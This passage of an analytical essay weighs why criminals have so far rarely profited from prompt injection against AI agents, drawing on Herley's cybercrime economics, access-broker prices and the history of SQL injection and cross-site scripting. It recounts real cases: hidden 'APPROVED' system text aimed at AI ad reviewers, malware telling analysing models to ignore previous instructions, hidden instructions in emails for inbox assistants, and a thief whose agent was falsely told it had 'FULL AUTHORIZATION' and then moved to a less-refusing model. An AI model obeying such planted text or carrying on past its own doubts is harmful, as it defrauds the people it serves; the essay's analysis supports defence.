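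Some criminals specialise in breaking into company networks and selling the access, and the same report includes their prices. Darkweb IQ, which tracks these sales, found that the average price fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. One median ransom would pay for about 135 purchases at the latest price, so a buyer could fail 99 times out of 100 and still recover the cost of access, though not the cost of the other work.

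An injection that makes a company's agent reveal a password gives criminals something similar to what they can already buy for $439. Darkweb IQ attributes the fall in price partly to a glut of logins stolen by infostealers, malware that copies the passwords saved on a computer. Much of this cheap access is of limited use, and accounts that control a whole network still sell at a premium. An injection that reached one of those accounts could be worth the trouble, but a criminal who needs only ordinary access can buy it.

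Fear of punishment explains little of the difference. In 2025 the FBI contributed to about 175 arrests in India over call centre fraud. That year it received more than 80,000 complaints about technical support scams and people posing as government officials, the two types of fraud it associates with such call centres. That is about one arrest for every 460 complaints, not counting arrests elsewhere. Criminals evidently accept this risk, and there is no obvious reason why prompt injection would be riskier, unless they steal in public view, as the thief in the Grok case did.

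### Why possible attacks may never become common

Microsoft researchers Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio studied a similar puzzle in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). They tried to explain why most internet users seemed to escape harm each year although so many attacks on them were possible. They argued that an attack on a large population has to be profitable on average. For example, someone who knows your dog's name may occasionally be able to guess your bank password, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

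The same objection applies to demonstrations of prompt injection. Blue41, for example, did not have to find out how many of Bunq's customers would ask the right question, type in their details and then fail to notice a theft.

Herley developed the argument in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014). In a scalable attack, such as spam, reaching twice as many people costs very little more. In a non-scalable attack, the criminal has to work on each target, so choosing the wrong ones wastes effort. Let d be the share of targets that would be profitable, and T the share of attacks that must succeed for the criminal to break even. Herley shows that when d is small, the criminal needs a sign that is about T/d times as common among profitable targets as among the rest.

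If one target in 10,000 is profitable and the criminal needs one success in 20 attacks, T/d is (1/20) ÷ (1/10,000), or 500. The criminal then needs a sign that is about 500 times as likely to appear in a profitable target as in an unprofitable one, and few signs are that reliable. Even after decades of medical research, a mammogram is only about 14 times as likely to be positive for a woman with breast cancer as for one without, according to the figures Herley cites.

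This fits tailored injection well. A criminal who wants to rob companies through their agents needs to find an agent with a susceptible model, access to something valuable and no effective check on its actions. Outsiders can rarely see any of this. They might learn from a job advertisement that a company uses agents, but many companies that use agents would be a waste of time to attack.

It also fits the main exceptions. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley argued that attacking individual targets is profitable only when a few of them are far more valuable than the rest and the attacker can tell which ones. Anyone could see what was in Grok's wallet on the blockchain. Cline's workflow file was also public, and a route into a popular coding tool was obviously valuable. Neither attacker had to search through thousands of worthless targets.

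The argument fits the licence scam less well. The scammer doesn't have to choose targets, because agents come to the page, and an agent that cannot pay costs the scammer almost nothing. The attack is scalable, and its main problem is that it takes little from each victim. Herley also noted that scalable attacks attract defenders because they are easy to see. Zscaler found the page, but the operator had kept the running-shoe site in the scheme after Unit 42 exposed it, so exposure may not deter operators much while a site is cheap to run.

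### Turning access into money

Herley thought stealing passwords was often easier than using them. Most bank transfers are reversible, so a thief needs a money mule, someone who receives the stolen money and forwards it in a form the bank can't recall. Mules often don't know they are moving stolen money, and each is useful only once or twice before banks start to reject the payments. A thief with a thousand passwords and five mules therefore gains almost nothing from another thousand passwords.

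In one case the FBI describes, an elderly person in Missouri who was buying a property in March 2025 sent more than $1.3 million to an account a criminal had chosen. The account's owner, the victim of a separate scam, had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The FBI had the account frozen. A month later, a city government office in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the account's bank checked with the sender's bank, which recalled the money.

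Prompt injection doesn't make cashing out easier if it only produces another bank login. The FBI says that cashing out a single account takeover can already involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to accounts at several banks. An injected agent that sends cryptocurrency removes the need for a money mule, which is one reason the Grok case is more worrying than its size suggests.

The history of ransomware suggests that any of these limits could change. In 2014 Herley considered bank passwords the best asset a thief could take from ordinary users, and described ransomware as a possible strategy that worked best on people without good backups. Ransomware gangs have since found that companies will pay ransoms and can do so in cryptocurrency. If criminals found an equally good way to collect money through agents, the argument that injection is unprofitable could become outdated just as quickly.

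### Why change a method that works?

Proofpoint speculates that criminals have too little incentive to change their methods on a large scale while deceiving people remains so effective. The FBI's figures support the premise that deception still works. Reported losses from payment fraud by impersonation rose from $2.77 billion in 2024 to $3.05 billion in 2025. A gang that makes a good living from this fraud would lose some of that income if it spent months learning to attack agents. For the gang to switch, injection has to be more profitable than its current work, which is much harder than covering its own costs.

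This explains why gangs keep phishing, but not why they don't add injections to it. The same email could carry a phishing link for the person and hidden text for the person's AI assistant. Some of the tools for sale would suit this. Criminals already used calendar invitations to deliver links to fake login pages. One of the new generators puts a payload in the meeting's agenda, where an assistant may read it even if the recipient hasn't accepted the invitation. In Proofpoint's example, the payload is an instruction to upload financial data and then delete the instruction itself.

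The extra cost to an established gang would be small, since one average payment fraud would cover a $150 subscription for 68 years. If gangs still don't attempt these attacks, they probably expect very little extra income. That would make sense if few recipients have an assistant that can send files out and will follow a stranger's instructions, or if the gang has no buyer for the files. Proofpoint doubted that an agent would process the text that one tool placed inside a PDF.

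Gangs may also worry that hidden text would make email filters more likely to block their messages, though the risk to an ordinary phishing campaign may be small, at least until filters improve. When someone uploaded one PDF containing such text to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many security products, none of them detected anything.

### Cheap copies, cheap tailoring and spies

One objection to the economic explanation is that a payload costs almost nothing to copy. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) studied AI agents that trade shares after reading news and social media. They estimated that an attack costs less than a cent, however many agents read the same post. At that cost, even a tiny success rate could make an attack profitable.

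In their tests, prompt injection changed the agent's decision only 14% of the time, compared with 62% for invented news. Two fake stories of about 30 words each worked for all 15 shares tested. Most of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. An invented story about an arrested chief executive contains no instruction, and the agent trades on it as its owner wanted it to trade on any news. People have long manipulated markets with false stories, so criminals who target trading agents may again do better with an older method.

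A successful attack led the agent to commit about $16,000 of the $20,000 it could spend, but that money goes into the market, not to the attacker. To profit, the attacker would have to bet on the share price beforehand, and enough agents would then have to trade to move it. Wang and Saxena assume an attacker with no capital, who could not place such a bet. The cost of writing a payload is only one part of C, so being able to copy a payload for free does not make it easier to profit from the attack.

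AI may also make it cheap to tailor an attack to each victim. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues argued that language models would let criminals do this, though some of the attacks they studied were still too expensive to use widely. They expected the incentive for such attacks to grow as models became cheaper.

This is a serious problem for Herley's argument, because an attack is non-scalable when each target takes work. In the earlier example, the criminal needed one success in 20. If AI cut the cost of each attempt by a factor of 100, one success in 2,000 would be enough, and T/d would fall from 500 to 5. A criminal could then choose targets using fairly weak signs, such as a company's announcement that it had bought a particular agent. But AI also lowers the cost of writing a convincing email to a person, so injection would not necessarily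 become more attractive than phishing. Cheaper attempts also would not produce more money mules.

This calculation doesn't apply to spies. Herley limits the argument to criminals who want money, and notes that other attackers have often succeeded as soon as they gain access. A spy who copies a company's plans through its email assistant doesn't need a money mule, and no bank can reverse the copying. If espionage through prompt injection is absent, low earnings therefore can't explain why.

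Some governments steal for money. Garcia (2025), in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*, cites Chainalysis's estimate that North Korea took about 59% of the more than $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency stolen in 2025. Its hackers can evidently turn very large thefts into usable money. They could do the same with money stolen through AI agents, but few agents hold enough to interest them.

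## AI as a criminal's tool, obstacle and target

Criminals who do not attack other people's AI agents may still rent a model and use it for the kinds of theft they already know how to commit.

An AI system can be a tool, an obstacle or a target in a crime. It is a tool when criminals use it against people or computers, for example to write phishing emails. It is an obstacle when it stands between criminals and a victim, for example by screening out scam advertisements. It is a target when hijacking it gives criminals direct access to money or data, as it did for the thief who emptied Grok's wallet.

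Most commercial models refuse to help with obvious crimes, so criminals who use one as a tool may have to trick it into complying, which security researchers call jailbreaking. A jailbroken model can do work for criminals but can reach only the files and accounts they connect to it, whereas hijacking someone else's agent can give them access to whatever its owner has connected.

### Why tool use came first

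AI tools make existing kinds of fraud more effective. US consumers reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, including $5.7 billion to investment scams, according to Federal Trade Commission figures in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Investment scams depend heavily on conversation, and a language model can hold many conversations at once in languages the scammer doesn't speak. Laura Spiekerman, whose company Alloy sells fraud prevention, calls fraud with AI "so convincing and so cheap to pull off" in Axios' *AI's threat to your money* (2026).

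Anyone with a phone and a bank account can already fall for an AI-written message. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that criminals who persuade a customer to authorise a transfer don't need to breach the bank's systems. The same customer could lose money through an indirect injection only if they used an agent that reads text from strangers and can make payments.

A criminal who uses AI as a tool can benefit immediately and see what it produces. If a model writes a clumsy email, the fraudster can read it and ask for another. But a criminal who sends a prompt injection to someone else's mailbox can't see what it does there. When it fails, they usually can't tell whether the model refused, a filter caught the message or the recipient has no AI assistant.

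Sophos' *AI in the underground*, a study of criminal forum posts up to April 2026, describes a busy trade in AI as a tool. Sellers offered access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, voice bots for fraudulent phone calls, and fake personas with matching photographs for romance fraud. From January, Sophos saw more criminals advertising for specialists to operate AI for them.

Leak Bazaar, a marketplace for stolen corporate files that its operators announced in March, could make stolen data easier to sell. The operators say machine learning separates useful documents from junk, so buyers can pay for only the part they want. If it works, the service could raise the value of documents stolen by any method, including through a hijacked email assistant.

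Sophos did not validate the sellers' claims, and some of the products were old tools with an AI feature added. It found that only a limited number of criminals had added generative AI to their tools for deceiving people. Forum members asked each other for help with basic setup, and some dismissed AI or worried that it would take their work. The most skilled criminals may not discuss their methods on forums, so the study could understate use. Still, if many criminals were only learning to use chatbots in April, it is less surprising that few had learned to hijack one through prompt injection.

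None of the products in Sophos' examples was built to hijack a victim's agent, although Proofpoint has found such tools for sale.

Some criminals had moved much faster. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one had used the company's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. A larger case followed in September 2026. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a single operator automated more than 100 attacks, broke into 27 organisations and stole more than 600,000 card records. The operator used Claude, DeepSeek and GLM models and spent about $25 per target, according to findings by the security company Gambit reported in *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026).

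The total for 100 targets is $2,500, or about $93 for each organisation breached. This excludes the operator's time and equipment, but using an AI tool may already be cheaper than buying access from a broker for $439. A criminal considering prompt injection has to compare it with using such a tool as well as with phishing.

### Three reports that headlines blur

Thieves now use AI to steal money, so a headline about AI and stolen money could mean that AI was the tool or the target. Three reports from late 2026 are easy to misread for this reason.

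| Report | Did criminals use AI? | Did anyone deceive an AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised payments at Indian firms | Yes, in attacks on financial firms | The public warnings describe no such deception |
| Theft of 737,793 payment cards | Yes, to look for weaknesses and probably to take the cards | Only the thief's own agent, whose instructions falsely stated that it had permission |
| AI agents in US bank accounts | No criminal use reported | No deception reported |

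India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, warned in November about payments that attackers triggered by altering business records. IANS's *CERT-In warns of AI-driven cyberattacks targeting payment systems across sectors* (2026) adds that the victims included technology companies supporting government payments.

AI's role in these payments is less clear than the headlines suggest. The Hacker News reports that CERT-In's evidence of AI agents scouting networks and adapting attacks came from separate threat-hunting across several sectors. The agency's other warnings connect AI more closely to theft.

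In a campaign called Crafty Falcon, attackers used publicly available AI hacking platforms against banks and other financial firms. According to IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026), they returned to some victims that had not fully fixed the original weaknesses, and increasingly struck at weekends and on holidays. CERT-In also found that AI agents had cut the time from break-in to final impact from days to a few hours in a campaign against Indian firms. CERT-In (2026) had already warned in May that attackers were using AI to speed up reconnaissance, phishing and malware development.

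Invoice fraud may not require prompt injection even when companies let AI agents approve payments. An agent that pays whatever the records show as due would pay a false invoice with no hidden instruction in it, for the same reason a clerk would.

The security company SOCRadar found a thief's server exposed on the internet, containing AI agents' logs and the stolen card numbers. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) describes the theft in detail. The thief first screened 188 merchants' websites to find which companies processed their card payments. Between 17 and 25 November, the thief then ran Strix, an open-source agent for security testing, against 26 payment and affiliate companies. SOCRadar believes with medium confidence that agents from a second open-source tool, Cairn, extracted the cards.

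The thief did not have to make up a claim of permission, because Strix's default instructions already included the false statement that the model had "FULL AUTHORIZATION". The model questioned the job once and then carried on. For the last four runs, the thief switched to a version of a DeepSeek model that its suppliers advertised as less likely to refuse. iTnews' *AI agents helped steal 93,000 Australian card numbers* reports that none of the agents refused a task.

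The thief deceived a tool they were using themselves. They got into the payment companies through known software flaws, weak database passwords and keys that people had left in public code. Hijacking a company's agent would have complicated the attack unnecessarily.

Several headlines made the theft sound cheaper or faster than it was. The full title of Ubergizmo's *Single-Prompt Cyberattack* (2026) includes "In Seconds", but the Strix runs alone took place over nine days. The "$3 a Target" in ThreatRoundup's headline refers to Strix's scans, but none of the three processors that lost cards appears in the Strix logs, according to InternetUA's *Хакер доручив ШІ-агенту шукати вразливості* (2026). Ubergizmo also gives a total of $230.03 for AI costs, which is almost $9 for each of the 26 companies. Paganini's title, *737,793 Payment Cards Found on Server Linked to AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026),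 is more cautious.

The thief's earnings are also unknown. Only 184,965 of the cards came with their security codes, and 400,250 had not expired. SOCRadar checked the format of the card numbers and the expiry dates but not whether the cards still worked, and it had not seen them for sale. But the thief had arranged the data in the layout that illegal card shops use.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an October article for Axios, that major American banks had detected unauthorised AI agents inside customers' accounts. The agents generally had the customers' permission and passwords, but not the permission of the banks, most of which require people to log in themselves. Mills told CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that "a lot of cases" were simply customers handing over their login details.

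A few agents contacted call centres or appeared to go beyond their users' instructions. Either an injection or an ordinary mistake by the model could have caused this. Mills reports no injection and no theft, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents accessing its platforms.

Many banks cannot tell whether a user directed an agent's activity, so a transfer by a hijacked agent might look no different from one the customer wanted. Digital Transactions (2026) describes that kind of theft and the argument over who should bear the loss, but as a scenario rather than an actual case.

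### Text written for AI filters

Criminals already use prompt injection in trades where AI filters obstruct them. One example is a page selling military glasses, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. To the company's knowledge, the page contained the first malicious injection against an AI ad reviewer to be found on a real website.

The hidden text was presented as new system instructions. It included a false claim that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement, and it repeated the word "APPROVED". Human visitors saw fake customer comments and eventually a "Buy Now" button. The injection was needed only to get the page past the reviewer. The scammers made their money from people who bought the glasses, as they could have done before language models existed.

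Tricking an AI ad reviewer is much easier to arrange than a theft through an agent. The operator of a fake library page has to wait for a visit from an agent that can make payments, whereas an ad platform with automated review sends its AI to the scammer's page, and the scammer needs only a favourable verdict. Advertisers also usually learn whether a platform has accepted their ad, so a scammer can change the wording and try again. This would make the method easy to improve, although Unit 42 knew of no case in which it had succeeded.

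Malware authors face a similar obstacle, because security companies use language models to help judge suspicious programs. In June 2025 the security company Check Point described a malware sample containing a message that instructed AI models analyzing it to ignore their previous instructions and report that they had found no malware. The message failed on both OpenAI models that Check Point tested. The program looked unfinished, more like an experiment than part of a criminal campaign.

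In December 2025 another security company, Koi Security, described a malicious npm package that contained a sentence assuring readers that the code was legitimate. The program never used this sentence, so its author must have meant it for people or software inspecting the code. Neither company reported that the text had fooled a security product in use.

Phishing emails can address both audiences at once. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the email security company Barracuda reported in October. A sample email used the same mailbox as sender and recipient to look like internal correspondence. It had a password-protected attachment, which filters have trouble inspecting, and gave the password in the message. Opening the attachment would lead to stolen login details or malware.

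The email also contained hidden text for the recipient's AI assistant. If the recipient overlooked the message, the assistant might describe it as legitimate or urgent in a summary of the inbox. The injection therefore gave the criminal a second chance to persuade the recipient, who still had to open the attachment. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino mentions no victims.

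Another of Barracuda's examples comes closer to theft through AI. An invoice email contained a hidden instruction for the assistant to add a false priority task to its summary, telling the employee to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary might then send money to the criminal. The injection would make ordinary payment fraud more credible, because the false request would come from the employee's own assistant. Mascellino presents the invoice as a real-world example, but gives no date, victim or sum.

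### Almost free to add

A scammer who already has a website and a supply of advertisements can write a hidden message in a few minutes and copy it to every page. The scammer doesn't need to find new victims or a new way to collect the money. C barely changes in the profit calculation, and the income comes from the existing scam, so even a low success rate can be worthwhile.

The main drawback of hidden text is that it may give the scam away. Suppose a scammer submits 1,000 advertisements and an AI reviewer normally approves 100 of them. If hidden text gets another 2% of the remaining 900 approved, the scammer gains 18. If the platform also looks for hidden instructions and catches 10% of the 100 that would have passed anyway, the scammer loses 10 and is still eight ahead. If it catches 20%, the scammer loses 20 and would have done better without the text. These invented numbers illustrate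 how a platform can make the trick unprofitable without detecting most of it.

Barracuda recommends removing hidden elements and invisible characters before an AI system reads the content. This is a good defence for an ad reviewer, which has little need for text that customers can't see. It is harder to use in malware analysis, because the hidden parts of a program are often the parts that matter. It also won't stop scammers who put their message in plain view, though customers may then notice it.

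Adding a prompt injection to a scam page takes so little effort that it is hard to judge how much confidence criminals have in the method. They may add one without knowing whether any AI will obey it, whereas a thief who spends weeks preparing an attack presumably expects it to work. More pages of this kind would be evidence that criminals know about prompt injection, but weak evidence that they are making money from it.

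### A step towards hijacking agents?

The history of spam suggests that criminals could keep deceiving filters for years without trying anything more ambitious. When email filters began to judge messages by their words in the early 2000s, spammers padded their emails with innocent words, which were useful only for delivering spam. Hidden messages to AI reviewers may have an equally narrow purpose. A scammer whose advertisement is approved has what they wanted, and they can gain nothing else from an ad reviewer that can only accept or reject a page.

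The opposite argument is that criminals who write prompt injections for AI filters are learning how to hide instructions, how to word them and which models follow them. This would help them attack agents, but they would still need to find out which agents have access to money and how to get past a payment limit. Getting a filter to output "approved" is also a poor test of whether an injection can make an agent complete several steps without its user noticing.

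Email assistants are the most likely place for criminals to move from treating AI as an obstacle to treating it as a target, because the same product can quickly change from one to the other. A malicious email can cause an assistant that only summarises invoices to mislead an employee. If the company later lets the assistant update suppliers' payment details, criminals could use a similar email to make it change those details itself, without needing a new way to reach the victim.

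The ad page and the malware samples therefore look like a separate use of prompt injection, which is likely to last as long as companies use AI to screen content. Barracuda's invoice email is a better sign of a move towards hijacking, because its hidden text is already aimed at a payment. Payment fraud gangs also have the bank accounts and money mules they would need to collect money sent by an agent.

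## How long earlier vulnerabilities took to be exploited by criminals

Payment fraud gangs may need more time to adopt prompt injection. Researchers have known about the attack for a little over four years, and criminals took longer than that to start using two older kinds of website attack on a large scale.

### SQL injection, 1998 to 2008

Willison compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. The pseudonymous hacker rain.forest.puppy (1998) published the first description of SQL injection in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, an article for the hacker magazine Phrack. A colleague had warned Microsoft, which reportedly replied that the attack was not a problem.

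| Date | Event | Years since the first description |
|---|---|---|
| December 1998 | Phrack publishes the article | 0 |
| February 2000 | The same hacker explains how to break into a live website's forum this way | 1.1 |
| February 2002 | A visitor reads customers' card numbers on the website of the clothing company Guess | 3.1 |
| September 2004 | A thief breaks into CardSystems, a payment processor | 5.7 |
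| August to December 2007 | One group breaks into 7-Eleven, Hannaford and Heartland | 8.6 to 9.0 |
| January 2008 | An automated attack has infected more than 70,000 websites | 9.0 |
| April 2008 | Automated attacks have infected over half a million web pages | 9.3 |

The early break-ins were not thefts. The hacker rain forest puppy published the method for one as a security advisory, *How I hacked PacketStorm* (2000). The visitor to the Guess site was a young programmer named Jacks, who counted more than 200,000 exposed card numbers. According to *FTC probes PetCo.com security hole* (2003), Jacks later found a similar hole at the pet shop chain PetCo, which closed it after a journalist told the company about it.

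*In the Matter of CardSystems Solutions, Inc* (2006), a complaint by the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, describes how a thief used SQL injection against CardSystems to install programs that sent out card data every four days. The thief obtained the magnetic stripe data of tens of millions of cards, and banks found several million dollars of purchases made with counterfeit cards.

Three years later, a group led by Albert Gonzalez was stealing data from one company after another. The Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Albert Gonzalez* (2009), lists five corporate victims, including Heartland, which lost more than 130 million card numbers. The group allegedly divided the stolen data into batches to sell wholesale. Other criminals were infecting websites automatically in the same months. The delay was therefore almost six years to the first large theft in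 this timeline, and about nine years to repeated crime by several groups.

Criminals may have started earlier than these dates. The FTC's *In the Matter of Guess?, Inc., and Guess.com, Inc* (2003) mentions reports of successful attacks on web applications from 2000 onwards. Until a California law took effect in July 2003, no US state required companies to tell customers about stolen data, so some thefts probably never became public.

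### Tools, data and a market

According to Microsoft's *SQL Injection Attack* (2008), SQL injection attackers used to target particular websites whose database structure they knew or had worked out. In late 2007 they began to use a general method that worked on almost any vulnerable page built with ASP, a Microsoft technology.

*The 10.000 web sites infection mystery solved* (Zdrnja, 2008) examined one of the attackers' tools. The tool searched Google for pages that looked vulnerable and attacked them to plant code its user had chosen. It also contacted a page called "pay.asp" on a Chinese website, so Zdrnja guessed that somebody was paying the attackers. A month later, *Danmec/Asprox SQL Injection Attack Tool Analysis* (Stewart, 2008) found that a network of hijacked computers previously used for phishing emails had started distributing a similar tool.

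As attackers automated SQL injection, they also began making money from it in a different way. A security researcher quoted in Dark Reading's *More Than 500,000 Websites Hit By New Form Of SQL Injection* (2009) said attackers had mostly targeted online shops, but could now use any site with many visitors. They planted code that tried to install malware, including programs that stole passwords, on the visitors' computers, so a site was worth attacking even if its database held no card numbers. The victims listed in Virus Bulletin's *Mass attack infects over half a million web pages* (2008) included websites of the United Nations and the British government.

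Valuable data had been online for much longer. Guess had sold clothes through its website since June 1998, and CardSystems had stored card data on its network since the same year. Online shopping grew a great deal afterwards, which gave thieves more targets, but the delay can't be explained by there being nothing to steal.

Thieves also needed buyers, because no small group could use millions of card numbers itself. Shadowcrew, an online marketplace for stolen cards and identity documents, was already large enough in September 2002 for a news site to profile it, according to *Feds Charge 28 in ID Theft Ring*. The Department of Justice's *Nineteen Individuals Indicted in Internet ‘Carding’ Conspiracy* (2004) describes a site with about 4,000 members, approved sellers and reviews of the goods. Prosecutors first alleged a trade in 1.7 million card numbers. The department's later *Six Defendants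 Plead Guilty in Internet Identity Theft and Credit Card Fraud* gives a figure of at least 1.5 million, with losses above $4 million.

The tools and the market arrived before or during the wave of crime, so they are plausible but unproven causes. Card thieves also had other methods. Out-Law News reports that Gonzalez and 10 others faced charges over more than 40 million card accounts taken from the retailer TJX and eight other companies, after the suspects had looked for shops with vulnerable wireless networks. Having other methods may have given criminals less reason to adopt SQL injection quickly, although these thefts don't belong in its timeline.

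### Cross-site scripting, 2000 to 2008

In cross-site scripting, an attacker plants code in a web page, and the code runs in the browser of anyone who opens the page. The timeline starts on 2 February 2000, when several US security bodies jointly issued a warning, the CERT Coordination Center's *CERT Advisory CA-2000-02 Malicious HTML Tags Embedded in Client Web Requests* (2000). The next day, a reader of a security mailing list asked in *Fwd* (Shockro, 2000) whether the attack could ever be more than an annoyance.

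For several years the best-known example was a prank. In October 2005, 5.7 years after the advisory, Samy Kamkar put a self-copying script on the social network MySpace. The script made anyone who viewed an infected profile send Kamkar a friend request, and it added a line to their own profile calling him their hero. It spread to more than a million profiles within a day. Kamkar stole nothing, but MySpace had to take the site down to remove the script.

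Criminals were using planted scripts on a large scale by early 2008, eight years after the advisory, but they had planted them through SQL injection, in the same wave of attacks on websites. Willison (2008), in *Mass Attack FAQ*, called the wave an "automated mass XSS attack" (XSS is short for cross-site scripting). The first profitable crime that relied on cross-site scripting alone is harder to date.

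### Days for one flaw, years for a class

Figures for individual software flaws seem to contradict these long delays. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, cites data from the security company Rapid7 showing that from July to September 2026, attackers started exploiting high-severity flaws an average of three days after disclosure. Of the 332 exploited flaws covered in CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026), attackers had tried 36% within a day of publication and 85% within 30 days.

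Other measures give much longer times. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old*, calculated a median of 242 days before CISA added a flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The calculation covered 1,732 flaws, and 45% took more than a year. CISA may list a flaw long after the first attack. It only started the catalogue in November 2021, so a flaw that criminals had used since 2015 would appear to have taken at least six years.

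The estimate from VulnCheck, a company that keeps a larger list, falls in between. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) analysed 495 flaws that joined the list in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Of the flaws, 23% had evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication.

Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that exploitation began an average of seven days before the vendor released a patch. In 2018, it began an average of 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By any of these measures, criminals who exploit a flaw usually do so much sooner than they exploited SQL injection as a class.

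Criminals never exploit most flaws. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that by the end of 2025, attackers had exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published that year. That count will rise as attackers exploit more of those flaws in later years.

KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) cites VulnCheck's ratio of about 1.4% for 2026, a year in which the number of recorded flaws had passed 100,000 by mid-November. As Garrity explains for the first half of the year, VulnCheck divides the number of newly exploited flaws of any age by the number of flaws published in the same period, so the ratio is not the chance that criminals will exploit a given flaw. It was 2.7% in late 2023 and has since fallen because publication grew faster than exploitation. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, keeps the two counts separate, partly because more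 organisations can now register flaws.

Criminals take longer to exploit a new class of flaw than a new flaw of a familiar class because they have more to work out. When somebody publishes a new SQL injection flaw today, criminals already know how the attack works, have tools for it and know where to sell what they steal, so they only have to adapt the method to one more product. In 1998, when SQL injection was new, they had to develop the method and find a way to profit from it.

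In November 2026, almost 28 years after the Phrack article, researchers published more than 100 flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records system, including SQL injection flaws. Attackers started using five of the new flaws against VulnCheck's decoy machines within 24 hours (Baines, 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*).

Hollebeek (2000), in *recent 'cross site scripting' CERT advisory*, corrected press reports that treated cross-site scripting as "a single bug or problem". Prompt injection is just as easy to mistake for a single flaw, but it is a class containing many separate flaws in particular products. The unauthorised release of Cline came eight days after Khan's disclosure, but that interval applies to a single flaw rather than to the class.

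Because criminals exploit few individual flaws, the lack of known criminal copies of demonstrated prompt injection attacks is somewhat less surprising. The *Promptware Kill Chain* paper collected 35 attacks by researchers and other testers. If criminals had a 1% chance of copying each attack, independently of the others, the chance that they copied none would be 0.99³⁵, or about 70%. But many of these attacks worked on popular products, so criminals should find them more attractive than the average flaw. If the chance of copying each attack were 5%, the chance of copying none would fall to 17%. The lack of known copies is therefore only weak evidence that criminals avoid prompt injection in particular.

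Criminals have been fairly quick to notice AI products in general. Garrity counted 28 exploited flaws in AI systems in the first half of 2026. In Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, attackers exploited two software flaws to steal credentials and install programs that mine cryptocurrency, two crimes they already knew how to make money from.

### The argument from precedent

People who expect prompt injection to follow the same course can argue as follows:

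1. Criminals took about six to nine years to exploit SQL injection on a large scale, and about eight to make mass use of planted scripts.
2. They did so once they had automated tools, enough valuable targets and a market for what they stole.
3. Prompt injection is only about four years old, and criminals still lack some of what they need to profit from it.
4. When a weakness is widespread and publicly known, criminals eventually exploit it on a large scale.
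5. The small amount of crime so far is therefore normal, and mass crime will probably follow.

The history supports the claim that the small amount of crime using prompt injection is normal. In March 2003, SQL injection was as old as prompt injection is now. It had led to reports of successful attacks and an exposure of card numbers, but no known theft on the scale of CardSystems. Criminals used it against CardSystems within the next 18 months.

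The prediction of mass crime depends on the fourth premise, which is much weaker. SQL injection and cross-site scripting are famous largely because so many attackers used them. A fair test would take every class of flaw that once alarmed researchers and count how many led to mass crime. It would have to include cases such as Spectre, a way of reading secrets by exploiting the design of computer processors. Researchers disclosed it in January 2018, and no known crime wave has followed.

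Two cases would also be too few even if someone had picked them at random. If only 22% of such classes led to mass crime, two random picks would both do so about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22), so the two cases here are just about compatible with a rate that low. They are also not independent, because the mass infections of 2008 belong to both timelines.

The second and third premises can equally support a shorter delay. Criminals in 1998 had to wait for large markets in stolen data and for tools that could find victims automatically. Today they have the markets, cryptocurrency and AI models that can write much of the software. If the lack of such markets and tools was the main obstacle, criminals should have turned prompt injection into a business faster than they did SQL injection, so four years with little criminal exploitation are harder to explain as an ordinary delay.

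One reply is that the delay for prompt injection should be measured from a later date. Guess was already taking card payments when Phrack published its article, whereas attackers could steal very little from the GPT-3 products of 2022. Measured from when agents with useful access became common, the delay is much shorter than four years. But that point has no obvious date, so anyone can defend the precedent indefinitely by moving it later.

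AI systems also change faster than the websites of the 2000s. The automated tools of 2008 worked because thousands of site owners were still running vulnerable code almost ten years after the first warning. An AI company can replace a model for all its customers at once, and a payload that worked on the old model may fail on the new one. So criminals might never get years of stable targets, as they did with SQL injection. But companies keep connecting new agents to new tools, and each connection may introduce an undiscovered flaw.

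The historical record is therefore a good reason not to treat four quiet years as proof of safety, but we can't use it to predict when mass crime will start or to reliably estimate how likely it is. It suggests the change could be quick. Zdrnja (2008), in *Mass exploits with SQL Injection*, recognised the January attack from a smaller one in November, and thought the attacker had since improved the program that searched for victims. SC Magazine (2008) put the January total at more than 70,000 websites, and by late April similar attacks had infected over half a million pages. The growth from a small campaign to attacks on that scale took about five months, after almost nine years of little visible mass crime.

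## Disclosure, bug bounties and repairs as a brake on attackers

An AI company can often repair a flaw for all its customers at once, unlike the owners of the websites infected in 2008. So if researchers report flaws before criminals find them, there may be little left to exploit. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe a case that seems to fit this explanation, involving Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. They call the private report and repair "a coordinated disclosure that prevented harm".

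### EchoLeak

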